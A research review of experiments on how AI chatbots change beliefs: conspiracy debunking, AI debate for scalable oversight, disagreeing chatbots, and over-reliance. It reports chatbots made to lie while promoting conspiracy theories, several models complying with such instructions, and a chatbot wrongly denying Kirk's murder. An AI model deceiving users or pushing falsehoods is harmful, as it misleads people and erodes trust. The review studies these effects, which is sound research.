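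Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, looked at people who tried a public version of the chatbot after reading about it in the news. Of those who finished, 61% became less certain of the theory they had described, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common pair of certainty ratings was 100 before and 100 after. These users were very different from the original participants, since 68% leaned towards the Democrats and more of them had a doctorate than had only finished high school. There was also no comparison group, and some of the 17% may have been joking or answering carelessly, so that figure isn't good evidence that the conversations backfire.

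### Which part of the conversation changes minds

*Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the conversation to find out why it works. Belief still fell when the researchers told people that the AI was trying to change their minds, asked them to debate the AI, or made its answers concise. It also fell when the AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version that failed had the AI try to persuade people without counter-evidence.

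Another possibility is that people give special weight to a machine, perhaps because they see it as neutral. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) tested this with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or some other poorly supported belief. Everyone talked to an AI, but the researchers told some people that they were talking to a human expert. Confidence in the belief fell both in this group and among those who were told they were talking to an AI, with no significant difference between the two. The effect doesn't seem to depend on people believing they are talking to a machine, but the experiment can't rule out deference, because people may defer to an expert as readily as to an AI.

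### Prejudice, elections and breaking news

Beliefs tied to prejudice might be harder to change. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, with 1,224 American adults and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their results suggest that tailoring arguments to each person may help, because people often gave different reasons for believing the same theory. Of the claims participants made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory, which alleges a plot to replace white Christians, 60% were made by only one participant.

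The conversation with the AI reduced belief by 13.1 points more than an unrelated chat did, close to the original result. Other participants read a statement that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no counter-arguments. The conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more than this statement did. If people had only wanted to give the socially acceptable answer, the statement should have worked nearly as well. Among the 266 people who had viewed Jews unfavourably, the conversation also improved attitudes towards Jews by 7.3 points compared with the unrelated chat.

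Rabb and colleagues estimated that half of the effect remained about a month later. It shrank largely because belief in the comparison group had fallen too. Participants who had the conversation kept most of their change, with an average rating of 82 before it, 67 after it and 70 a month later.

Beliefs about election fraud were harder to change. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments before the 2024 presidential election with 1,802 Republicans who believed fraud had affected the 2020 election. One version of the chatbot tailored its arguments to each person's claims, and a second also tailored them to the person's values. The evidence-based conversation lowered people's confidence in their own claim by only about 3 points compared with a chat about cats and dogs.

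Hopkins and colleagues also had a chatbot tell people that they were wrong without giving reasons or evidence. This didn't affect people's confidence in their own specific claim. But on the broader question of whether fraud had changed the election result, it lowered belief by 3.3 points, slightly more than the evidence-based conversation did (2.8). So beliefs can shift without evidence, at least by small amounts.

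It is not clear why the effects were so much smaller than in the 2024 study, where people who brought up fraud in the 2020 election moved by 10.6 points. The participants may have been less attentive, as respondents from their survey company tend to be, but people from the same company moved by 11 points in an extra experiment for the 2024 study. The approaching election may also have made people more defensive.

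Conspiracy theories about recent events present a different problem, because nobody has yet gathered the evidence against them. They can also do harm quickly. Scores of arson attacks followed the 2020 rumour that 5G towers were spreading the coronavirus (Uko, 2026, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*). Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (2026, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*). Some participants read a list of 15 checked facts instead of talking to a chatbot.

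| Belief | Participants | Fall compared with an unrelated chat | Fall compared with a simpler message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any conspiracy theory | 2,190 | 16.8 and 12.3 points | Not tested |
| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 1,224 | 13.1 points | 9.3 points (statement that the belief is a dangerous conspiracy theory) |
| Attempt on Trump's life | 472 | 7.0 points | 5.6 points (list of facts) |
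| Killing of Kirk | 1,042 | 7.5 points | 6.5 points (list of facts) |
| Fraud in the 2020 election | 1,802 | 3.1 points | 2.4 points (contradiction without evidence) |

The falls are on a 0–100 scale and concern the belief that people had put in their own words.

After the attempt on Trump's life, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution, recommended credible sources and asked questions such as what evidence would count against the person's suspicions. These methods are closer to the habits that help against confirmation bias. But the researchers didn't randomly vary the chatbot's methods, so they can't say whether these ones caused the change in people's beliefs.

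In 34 conversations after Kirk's death, the chatbot wrongly told people that he had not been murdered. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversation, compared with three from the unrelated chat and none from the group that read a list of facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues assumed that the dropouts' beliefs had not changed. Under harsher assumptions about the dropouts, the conversation still beat the unrelated chat, but its advantage over the list was no longer certain.

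The evidence is mixed on whether the conversations made people more careful in general, and so slower to believe the next theory. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had discussed the first with the chatbot had about half the odds that others had of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. But people who had discussed Kirk's death were no less inclined than others to believe conspiracy theories about a later church shooting.

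### Warnings that the AI is politically biased

In most of these experiments, participants had no particular reason to see the chatbot as a political opponent. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment that gave some participants such a reason. In it, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest warning added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

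Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, which reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally.

People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more rather than disengaging, much as Edwards and Smith's participants searched harder for flaws in arguments they disliked. A photograph of Altman is little help in judging an argument about tax cuts, although it is reasonable to be wary of a biased source. The warning also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, so it may reduce their exposure to contrary evidence later.

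Still, nearly three-quarters of the effect remained after the strongest warning, so people in this experiment did not need to believe the chatbot was neutral to learn from it.

### What the conversations do to confirmation bias

The debunking experiments are good evidence that committed believers do not ignore everything that contradicts them. Guess and Coppock had already found that contrary evidence rarely backfires, and these studies extend that finding to strongly held beliefs that participants themselves chose to name.

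People may still not have weighed the evidence fairly. In Rabb and colleagues' experiment, the average rating fell from 82 to 67, so the average participant still thought the theory more likely true than false after the conversation. If one person had given both ratings, their odds would have fallen from about 4.6:1 to 2.1:1. By Bayes' rule, that person would have treated the whole conversation as evidence only a little over twice as likely if the theory was false as if it was true. The historical evidence against most antisemitic conspiracy theories is vastly stronger than that. Confirmation bias could explain the small response, but so could distrust of the chatbot or a general tendency to underreact to strong evidence. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give the same people equally strong evidence for something they believe and see whether they respond more to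 it.

The experiments provide even less evidence about biased search, because the chatbot did the searching. Researchers paid participants to engage with a case against their own view, which few believers would look for unprompted. Costello, Pennycook and Rand themselves doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. None of the studies tracked which sources people read afterwards.

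The 2024 study did measure intentions. People who had talked to the chatbot were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory. This is probably good if the accounts spread falsehoods, but it also means reading less from a side they now disagree with. Someone who had changed sides but was still just as selective about what they read would do the same.

The conversations mostly changed what people believed, and it is unclear whether they improved how people reason. The worry is that an AI could just as easily persuade people of whatever its designers chose.

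### Suggestions that shift opinions without an argument

Writing assistants can also influence people without appearing to argue. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which the information scientist Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested ways to continue their sentences, with suggestions that favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

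*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports two later experiments, with 2,582 people in total. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and warning them about its bias did not prevent this. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the suggestions can influence even people who don't use them.

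Warnings did weaken ChatGPT's influence in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that people can argue back when a chatbot openly disagrees with them. A suggested ending to their own sentence may feel more like their own thought, so they may not realise there is anything to resist.

### How much it helps that facts do most of the work

One could reply that debunking works differently. In *Just the facts*, persuasion without evidence had no effect, and Rabb and colleagues' bare statement had much less effect than a full conversation. If people respond mainly to evidence, an AI arguing for a true claim should have an advantage, because more good evidence supports true claims.

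*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and most of these theories were false. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. It was allowed to lie in all but one of the experiments.

With an ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief fell by 12.9 points when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory and rose by 11.9 points when it argued for one. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. Of the chatbot's main factual claims, 22.8% of those supporting the theories were false, compared with 4.5% of those opposing them. People rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them. On average, then, people responded to apparent facts whether or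 not they were true.

This isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning, because someone who hears about a document during a conversation often can't tell that the chatbot made it up, and the document might be good evidence if it were real. But it does mean that the reply only partly answers the worry. The reply shows that people want reasons and that bare assertion usually isn't enough, but not that people can tell good reasons from bad ones.

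The truth had some advantages. In the first of the four experiments, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When a second conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. People were also much more willing to post against a theory after the chatbot argued against it than to post in favour of one after the chatbot argued for it.

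Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at 11.0. The rise shrank partly because the chatbot sometimes stopped defending the theory. But true statements could still mislead people when the chatbot chose them selectively and left out the context, much as Chandra and colleagues' model predicts.

Developers can build in some of this protection. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused when instructed to raise belief in conspiracy theories and often argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

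Trust in the source also matters, although facts account for most of the effect. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. The chatbot in the 2024 study also had a larger effect on people who trusted AI. Participants could rarely check its claims during the conversation, so accepting its evidence partly meant trusting it.

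## Experiments with two-sided arguments and open disagreement

Debunking chatbots argue for a conclusion that their designers have chosen. That works when the designers know the answer, but on many disputed questions nobody knows in advance which side is right. An assistant could instead show people the case against their view and let them decide. Researchers have tested this by having an AI write an argument for each answer, having two AIs debate, and having a chatbot disagree with whatever the user believes. However, opposing arguments can also lead people to abandon a true belief.

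Some of this work comes from research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can check AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. The researchers used questions with right answers so they could measure whether people became more accurate, not just whether they changed their minds.

### Reading both arguments before asking the AI

In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, half of the 192 participants read an AI-written argument for each answer before discussing the question with GPT-3.5. This resembles the old technique of considering the opposite, except that the AI wrote the opposing case.

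The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. Belief in its answer rose by 1.07 in log-odds among people who had read both arguments, compared with 1.60 among those who had only chatted with it. Someone who started at 50% would end at 74% in the first case and 83% in the second.

Some of this extra caution was useful, since it helped on the questions the model got wrong, with no sign of harm on the others. But Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Their planned test of whether the arguments helped people follow the model more selectively found no clear effect. Overall accuracy did not clearly improve either, and neither group did better than people would have done by copying the model's answers.

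People who read both arguments had a worse Brier score than people who read none, 0.376 compared with 0.329. These scores are probably on the scale that runs from 0 to 2, not the usual 0 to 1. In the group without arguments, 31% of the answers were wrong, so even if everyone had been 99% sure of every answer, the group's score on the usual scale would have been only about 0.30, which is below the reported 0.329. Halving the scores gives about 0.19 with the arguments and 0.16 without them.

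Recchia and colleagues suggest that the arguments worsened the score because they reduced people's trust in a model that was usually right. That is probably only part of the explanation, because both groups would have scored about 0.19 if everyone in one group had ended up 83% confident in the model's answer and everyone in the other 74%. People who read both arguments may also have varied more in how much their confidence changed, with some becoming very sure of a wrong answer.

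The model dates from early 2023, so the result is limited evidence about today's assistants. Recchia and colleagues also point out that trying to make a model contradict itself would not expose one that is wrong but consistent.

### Checking the AI's answer online

The second experiment tested whether people could find the other side on their own. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, people gave a probability, read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and then gave a new probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right; it was right 75% of the time. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability.

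Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For example, when people had to choose which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the list included an instruction to look up the two verbs that differed, because one might mean "scream".

These lists didn't help. People got 73% of the questions right with them and 74% without. The lists made people slower to accept GPT-4's answer when it was right, but no slower when it was wrong. One likely reason is that the lists were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

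The online research itself had a more worrying effect. It moved people towards the right answer on average, but it also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when that answer was wrong. This happened even among the 39 people who were offered a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias. An answer that is wrong overall can still contain many true statements, and people may have become more confident each time they found support for one of them.

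Another possible explanation is that the easily found evidence was misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so even someone unbiased might have become more confident in the wrong answer. Researchers could test this by having some people search before they see the AI's answer and others search afterwards. If the order made no difference, confirmation bias would be a poor explanation.

Results from a small extra group suggest that seeing the AI's answer does matter. Ten people answered the questions with web search alone and averaged 73% right, about the same as everyone else. But their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. If people mostly adopt an AI's answers, their accuracy will move towards the AI's, which helps weak researchers and hurts strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish this effect, but comparing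 averages would not show it.

In the published version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues treat the first experiment as preliminary and limit their negative conclusions to the simple methods they tested. They did not test a full debate, in which each side can answer the other.

### Two AIs debating a contested claim

The idea behind AI debate is that a false claim should be harder to defend than to expose. If two equally capable systems argue opposite sides, the one defending the truth should have an advantage, even when the judge knows less than either of them.

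*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 68 Americans, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. They judged claims that scientists had checked against published research. Each person first said whether they thought a claim was true and how confident they were. In some sessions, they then questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides over three rounds. In others, they questioned a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for one side, which was correct half of the time.

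The share of correct answers rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with the single adviser. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335. Among participants with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose by about 20 points after talking to the single adviser and about 10 points after a debate.

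Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points from the starting level, both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. The paper's summary compares debate with the single adviser instead, and reports an advantage of 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. These advantages differ because the single adviser lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. The 4.7-point advantage among sceptics could be due to chance.

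Debate was better at preserving right answers than at correcting wrong ones that people held confidently. Among people who began at least 70% confident, 13.1% of right answers became wrong after a debate, about half the rate with the single adviser. Only a third of this group's wrong answers became right, compared with 61.5% among people who began less than 40% confident.

A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also tests claims about climate change and reports that debate outperformed the single adviser by 4% to 10% across the two subjects. The result is therefore less likely to depend on something specific to the pandemic.

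### How reliable the single adviser has to be

With an adviser that is right half of the time, researchers can study responses to good and bad advice equally well, but few people would knowingly use such an assistant. Researchers can use Rahman and colleagues' results to estimate how an adviser that was right more often would have compared with debate.

| Single adviser's position | Participants who were right before | Participants who were right after |
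|---|---|---|
| Right, and agreed with the participant | 100% | 89.6% |
| Right, but disagreed with the participant | 0% | 74.7% |
| Wrong, but agreed with the participant | 0% | 18.9% |
| Wrong, and disagreed with the participant | 100% | 49.3% |

Taking the number of sessions in each row into account, people finished with the right answer 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If the adviser is right on a share *r* of questions, then

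accuracy with a single adviser = 84% × *r* + 37% × (1 − *r*)

The formula gives 70.1%, the accuracy people achieved after a debate, when the adviser's reliability *r* is about 70%. An adviser has to be more reliable than that to do better than debate. At 95% reliability, the formula gives an accuracy of 82%.

This estimate assumes that people would respond to a more reliable adviser in the same way. If they knew it was usually right, they would probably follow it more often, which would help when it was right and do more damage when it was wrong. A model that gives better advice might also debate better. Still, the estimate helps explain why the two research teams reached such different conclusions. Recchia and colleagues' models were right 75% of the time, so hearing the other side had little room to improve on following the AI, whereas Rahman and colleagues' adviser was no more accurate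 than chance.

Anyone who reports that debate works better than a single assistant should therefore also report how accurate the assistant was. Current models answer settled factual questions correctly far more than 75% of the time, so giving equal space to both answers would probably make people less accurate on those questions. But people are still very vulnerable to a usually reliable assistant's mistakes, because they have little practice at noticing them.

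### Chatbots that always disagree

A simpler way to confront people with the other side is to have a chatbot oppose whatever they say. When an adviser did this (bottom and second rows of the table), it persuaded three-quarters of the people who were wrong to adopt the right answer, but it also persuaded half of the people who were right to abandon it. Overall accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, because at these rates constant disagreement improves accuracy only if people start out right less than about 60% of the time.

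This matters for interpreting experiments on questions with no right answer, where researchers can see that people changed their minds but not whether they should have. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students prepared for a discussion by talking to a chatbot about whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The GPT-3.5 chatbot opposed the student's arguments, supported them or gave one argument on each side.

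After the conversation, 59% of students who had talked with the opposing chatbot changed their answer, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the supportive one. Song and colleagues see the change as a sign of openness. But a third of the students whose chatbot only agreed with them also changed their answer, which suggests that many of them had no settled opinion. The groups were also small, with fewer than 30 students in each. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, and the difference between the opposing and supportive ones narrowly missed significance.

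A change of answer is also a crude measure, because someone whose confidence drops from 90% to 60% has reconsidered a great deal without changing sides. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) separates the side a person takes from how strongly they believe it. In a 2026 Michigan study of 482 people facing dilemmas, agreement raised confidence but disagreement did not lower it. If this is generally true, an assistant that agreed with people half the time and disagreed half the time would still make them more confident on average.

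The students in Song and colleagues' study then discussed the same topic by text with a person who, unknown to them, was a research assistant. Following a script, the research assistant disagreed at first and then worked towards a consensus. Students who had talked to the supportive chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges, compared with 31% for those who had faced the opposing chatbot. Open disagreement was about equally rare in both groups, so practising against an opposing chatbot did not make students more quarrelsome. It may have made them more attentive to arguments, because they more often mentioned good reasoning when describing what they liked about the research assistant, while those who had talked to the supportive chatbot more often mentioned friendliness.

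Students trusted the opposing chatbot less (4.6 on a seven-point scale) than the balanced one (5.5) or the supportive one (5.2). Some of this distrust was reasonable. The chatbot was instructed to oppose the student no matter what, so it had to switch sides if the student came to agree with it. One student called it unreliable because it had changed its opinion after a single question. If an assistant always disagrees, its disagreement gives people no information about what the evidence supports, and those who realise this have good reason to ignore the disagreement and consider only its arguments.

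Disagreement may still make people think harder. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on why people choose agreeable AI, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot challenged them wrote longer replies, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more than those whose chatbot validated them. Longer replies suggest effort, but people can also put effort into defending a mistake.

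### How much people argue back

Whether people use that effort to examine an opposing argument or to resist it may depend on what they think they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People who thought they were talking to a person argued back, while those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, gave fewer reasons for their own position and were persuaded more.

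Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying to change a machine's. Participants argued more when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded, and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when people read a message they could not answer. Since arguing makes people think of more reasons for their existing views, they may consider the other side more fairly when an AI presents it than when a human opponent does.

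A fairer hearing doesn't guarantee a better judgement, because people who argue less may also check claims less. The bias warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made people argue more. This resistance did harm because the chatbot was opposing mistaken beliefs, but it would have protected people if the chatbot had been wrong.

### Assistants with a political slant

*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* describes randomised trials in which 2,500 participants evaluated information with the help of versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings. With partisan assistants, participants performed better, engaged more with the task and showed less bias in their evaluations than with neutral ones. The benefits were greater when the assistant's views opposed the participant's own.

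The proposed explanation is that a neutral assistant encourages automation bias. People may see no reason to question an assistant that appears to have no opinion, but may remember to think for themselves when its slant is obvious. Similarly, Recchia and colleagues found that people were less confident in the AI's answer after reading arguments for both sides, although this added caution did not clearly raise accuracy.

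People underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones, so a company that relied on users' impressions would probably choose neutral assistants, even though they were less effective. Giving people two assistants, one leaning to each side of their own position, closed the gap between how helpful the AI seemed and how well people did.

These results don't justify releasing partisan chatbots and letting people choose among them. The researchers assigned the assistants, and participants benefited most when the assistant's views differed from their own. Given a choice, many people would probably pick one that shared their politics, as they do with newspapers. A slant can also do harm when people don't know about it. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes experiments in which Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot, without being told that it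 might lean one way, and then made political decisions. An assistant that discloses its slant and appears alongside one with the opposite slant avoids much of this danger.

### When opposing arguments help

Opposing arguments are most useful when the person is likely to be wrong or the AI is not very reliable. An assistant can rarely tell whether a particular user is wrong, but it may be able to estimate how often it gets similar questions right. If that estimate is 60%, presenting the best case for each answer is a sensible default. At 99%, it would help people more to give its answer, the strongest objection to it, and why that objection fails.

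Hearing a real argument for the other answer also seems to matter. GPT-4's research lists mostly directed people to check individual steps in the answer they had just read, and people became more confident in it. The paired arguments gave people two complete answers to compare. The DAX and MED version of Wason's puzzle may have helped people in a similar way.

Timing is another plausible influence. In one of Recchia and colleagues' two experiments, people read the paired arguments before the AI gave its own answer. In the other, they did online research after seeing the AI's answer. Confirmation bias should be weaker in the first case, because people do not yet have the AI's conclusion to defend. But the experiments also differed in many other ways, including the model, the pay and the time spent on each question, so comparing them can't show whether timing mattered. A better experiment would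 give everyone the same two arguments and the same AI answer, and vary only which came first.

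## Experiments on over-reliance and on reasoning after the AI is removed

People may just adopt an assistant's conclusion, however fairly it presents the arguments. Researchers study this by counting how often people accept an AI's wrong answers, measuring how much effort they make, or testing them after the AI is taken away. These measures can give different results. People can study an explanation carefully and still miss the mistake in it, or make little effort and still answer correctly because the AI happens to be right. They can also get worse at a task even if the AI never misleads them, because it did the work they would have learned from.

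### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, secretly controlled whether an AI's answers were right. In three experiments, a total of 1,372 people answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

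In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation for each. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right on questions where it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% where it was set to give the wrong one. The chatbot group's scores include the nearly half of questions on which people didn't consult it. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

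The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Chatbot users who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Since about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, its users got roughly 51% right, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 points for people working alone.

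Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong answers misled people, but weaker evidence that people hadn't scrutinised them, because someone could have read a faulty explanation closely and found it convincing. The 80% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to come up with on their own, so some would have given it anyway. For these people, the chatbot may have confirmed a first guess instead of replacing their judgement. Asking participants for their own answer before they opened the chat would have helped to distinguish those whose guess was confirmed from those whose judgement was replaced.

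In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question cut accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. With that limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice still answered 71% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right, but only 12% when it was wrong.

### What the break-even point measures

If the AI is right on a share *r* of questions, the gains and losses in the first experiment cancel out when

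25 × *r* = 15 × (1 − *r*)

This gives *r* = 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5% (36% with the unrounded figures). If people behaved the same way with any chatbot, they would benefit from one that was right only 40% of the time, even though they got 45.8% right on their own.

A low break-even point could reflect good judgement, because someone who copied every answer would need an AI at least as accurate as they were to break even. But people can also achieve one by copying the chatbot only when they don't know the answer, which Recchia and colleagues suspect many did in an earlier experiment. The chatbot's mistakes wouldn't lower these people's scores, since they would have got those questions wrong anyway, and any correct answer it gave them would raise their scores.

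A low break-even point can also mean that people were doing badly to begin with. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was right.

| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for right answers, no feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
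| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The people with payment and feedback reasoned better by every other measure. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. Yet they needed a much better AI than the other group did to do as well with it as without it, because they would have done much better alone.

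### Persistence and performance without the AI

People can become worse at a task even when the AI's answers are all correct. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three randomised experiments. In the first, people practised on 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, and could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. The other two experiments were similar.

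| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that test without understanding fractions. As a result, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group, compared with six of the 191 who had the AI. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The difference in problems solved then shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

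Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up, because a wrong answer carried no penalty. In each experiment, the increase in skipping was about half as large as the drop in problems solved, so up to about half of the drop could come from people not trying rather than being unable to solve the problems. The participants earned a flat fee and had just lost a useful tool without warning, so they might try harder on a problem they cared about. The researchers also tested them immediately, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts even a day.

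In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. This could be because answers do more harm than hints, but the people who asked for answers may also have been less able or less determined to begin with. Those who said they hadn't used the AI at all were probably more able or more determined from the start, since they solved 89%, compared with 77% for the comparison group, which also had no help. Scores on the earlier test didn't differ significantly between these groups, but that test had only three easy problems.

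Working with fractions is very different from judging contested evidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) is more relevant, and reports that conversations with an AI made people believe misinformation less but did not build a lasting ability to recognise it.

### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin studied 52 programmers learning to use an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary of the research, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. Those with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

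The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. People need the same skill to catch an AI's mistakes, so relying on AI while learning could make over-reliance harder to avoid later.

Programmers' scores varied widely with how they used the assistant. Those who handed over all the coding averaged 39%, those who gradually came to do so averaged 35%, and those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Those who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as programmers without AI. Programmers who asked for explanations along with the code did at least as well, as did those who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood. Apart from the follow-up questions, this last approach looked almost identical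 to handing over the work.

These patterns are only suggestive, because each describes between two and seven people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI and practice habits, notes that Shen and Tamkin reported no formal test of where the effect was concentrated. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious.

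Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, avoided part of this problem by randomly varying how many points people lost for requesting help. In their experiment, 124 people solved puzzles in which they put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with help available to two of the three groups, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. A solved puzzle earned one point.

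People without help improved the most, by 1.95 correct placements per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This order would be expected if help replaces practice, but the evidence is weak because the difference between no help and cheap help was significant only on a lenient one-sided test. By the end, the three groups were about equally accurate, but the group that had cheap help was slower.

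Once Wu and colleagues accounted for initial ability, the number of requests a person made did not predict how much they improved, but the share of time they spent working before asking did. Someone who asks often, but only after trying, may therefore lose little. But this is only a correlation, and keen learners may both work longer before asking and improve faster.

### Giving the AI too little weight

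People also make the opposite mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 Americans whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o and could then search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement.

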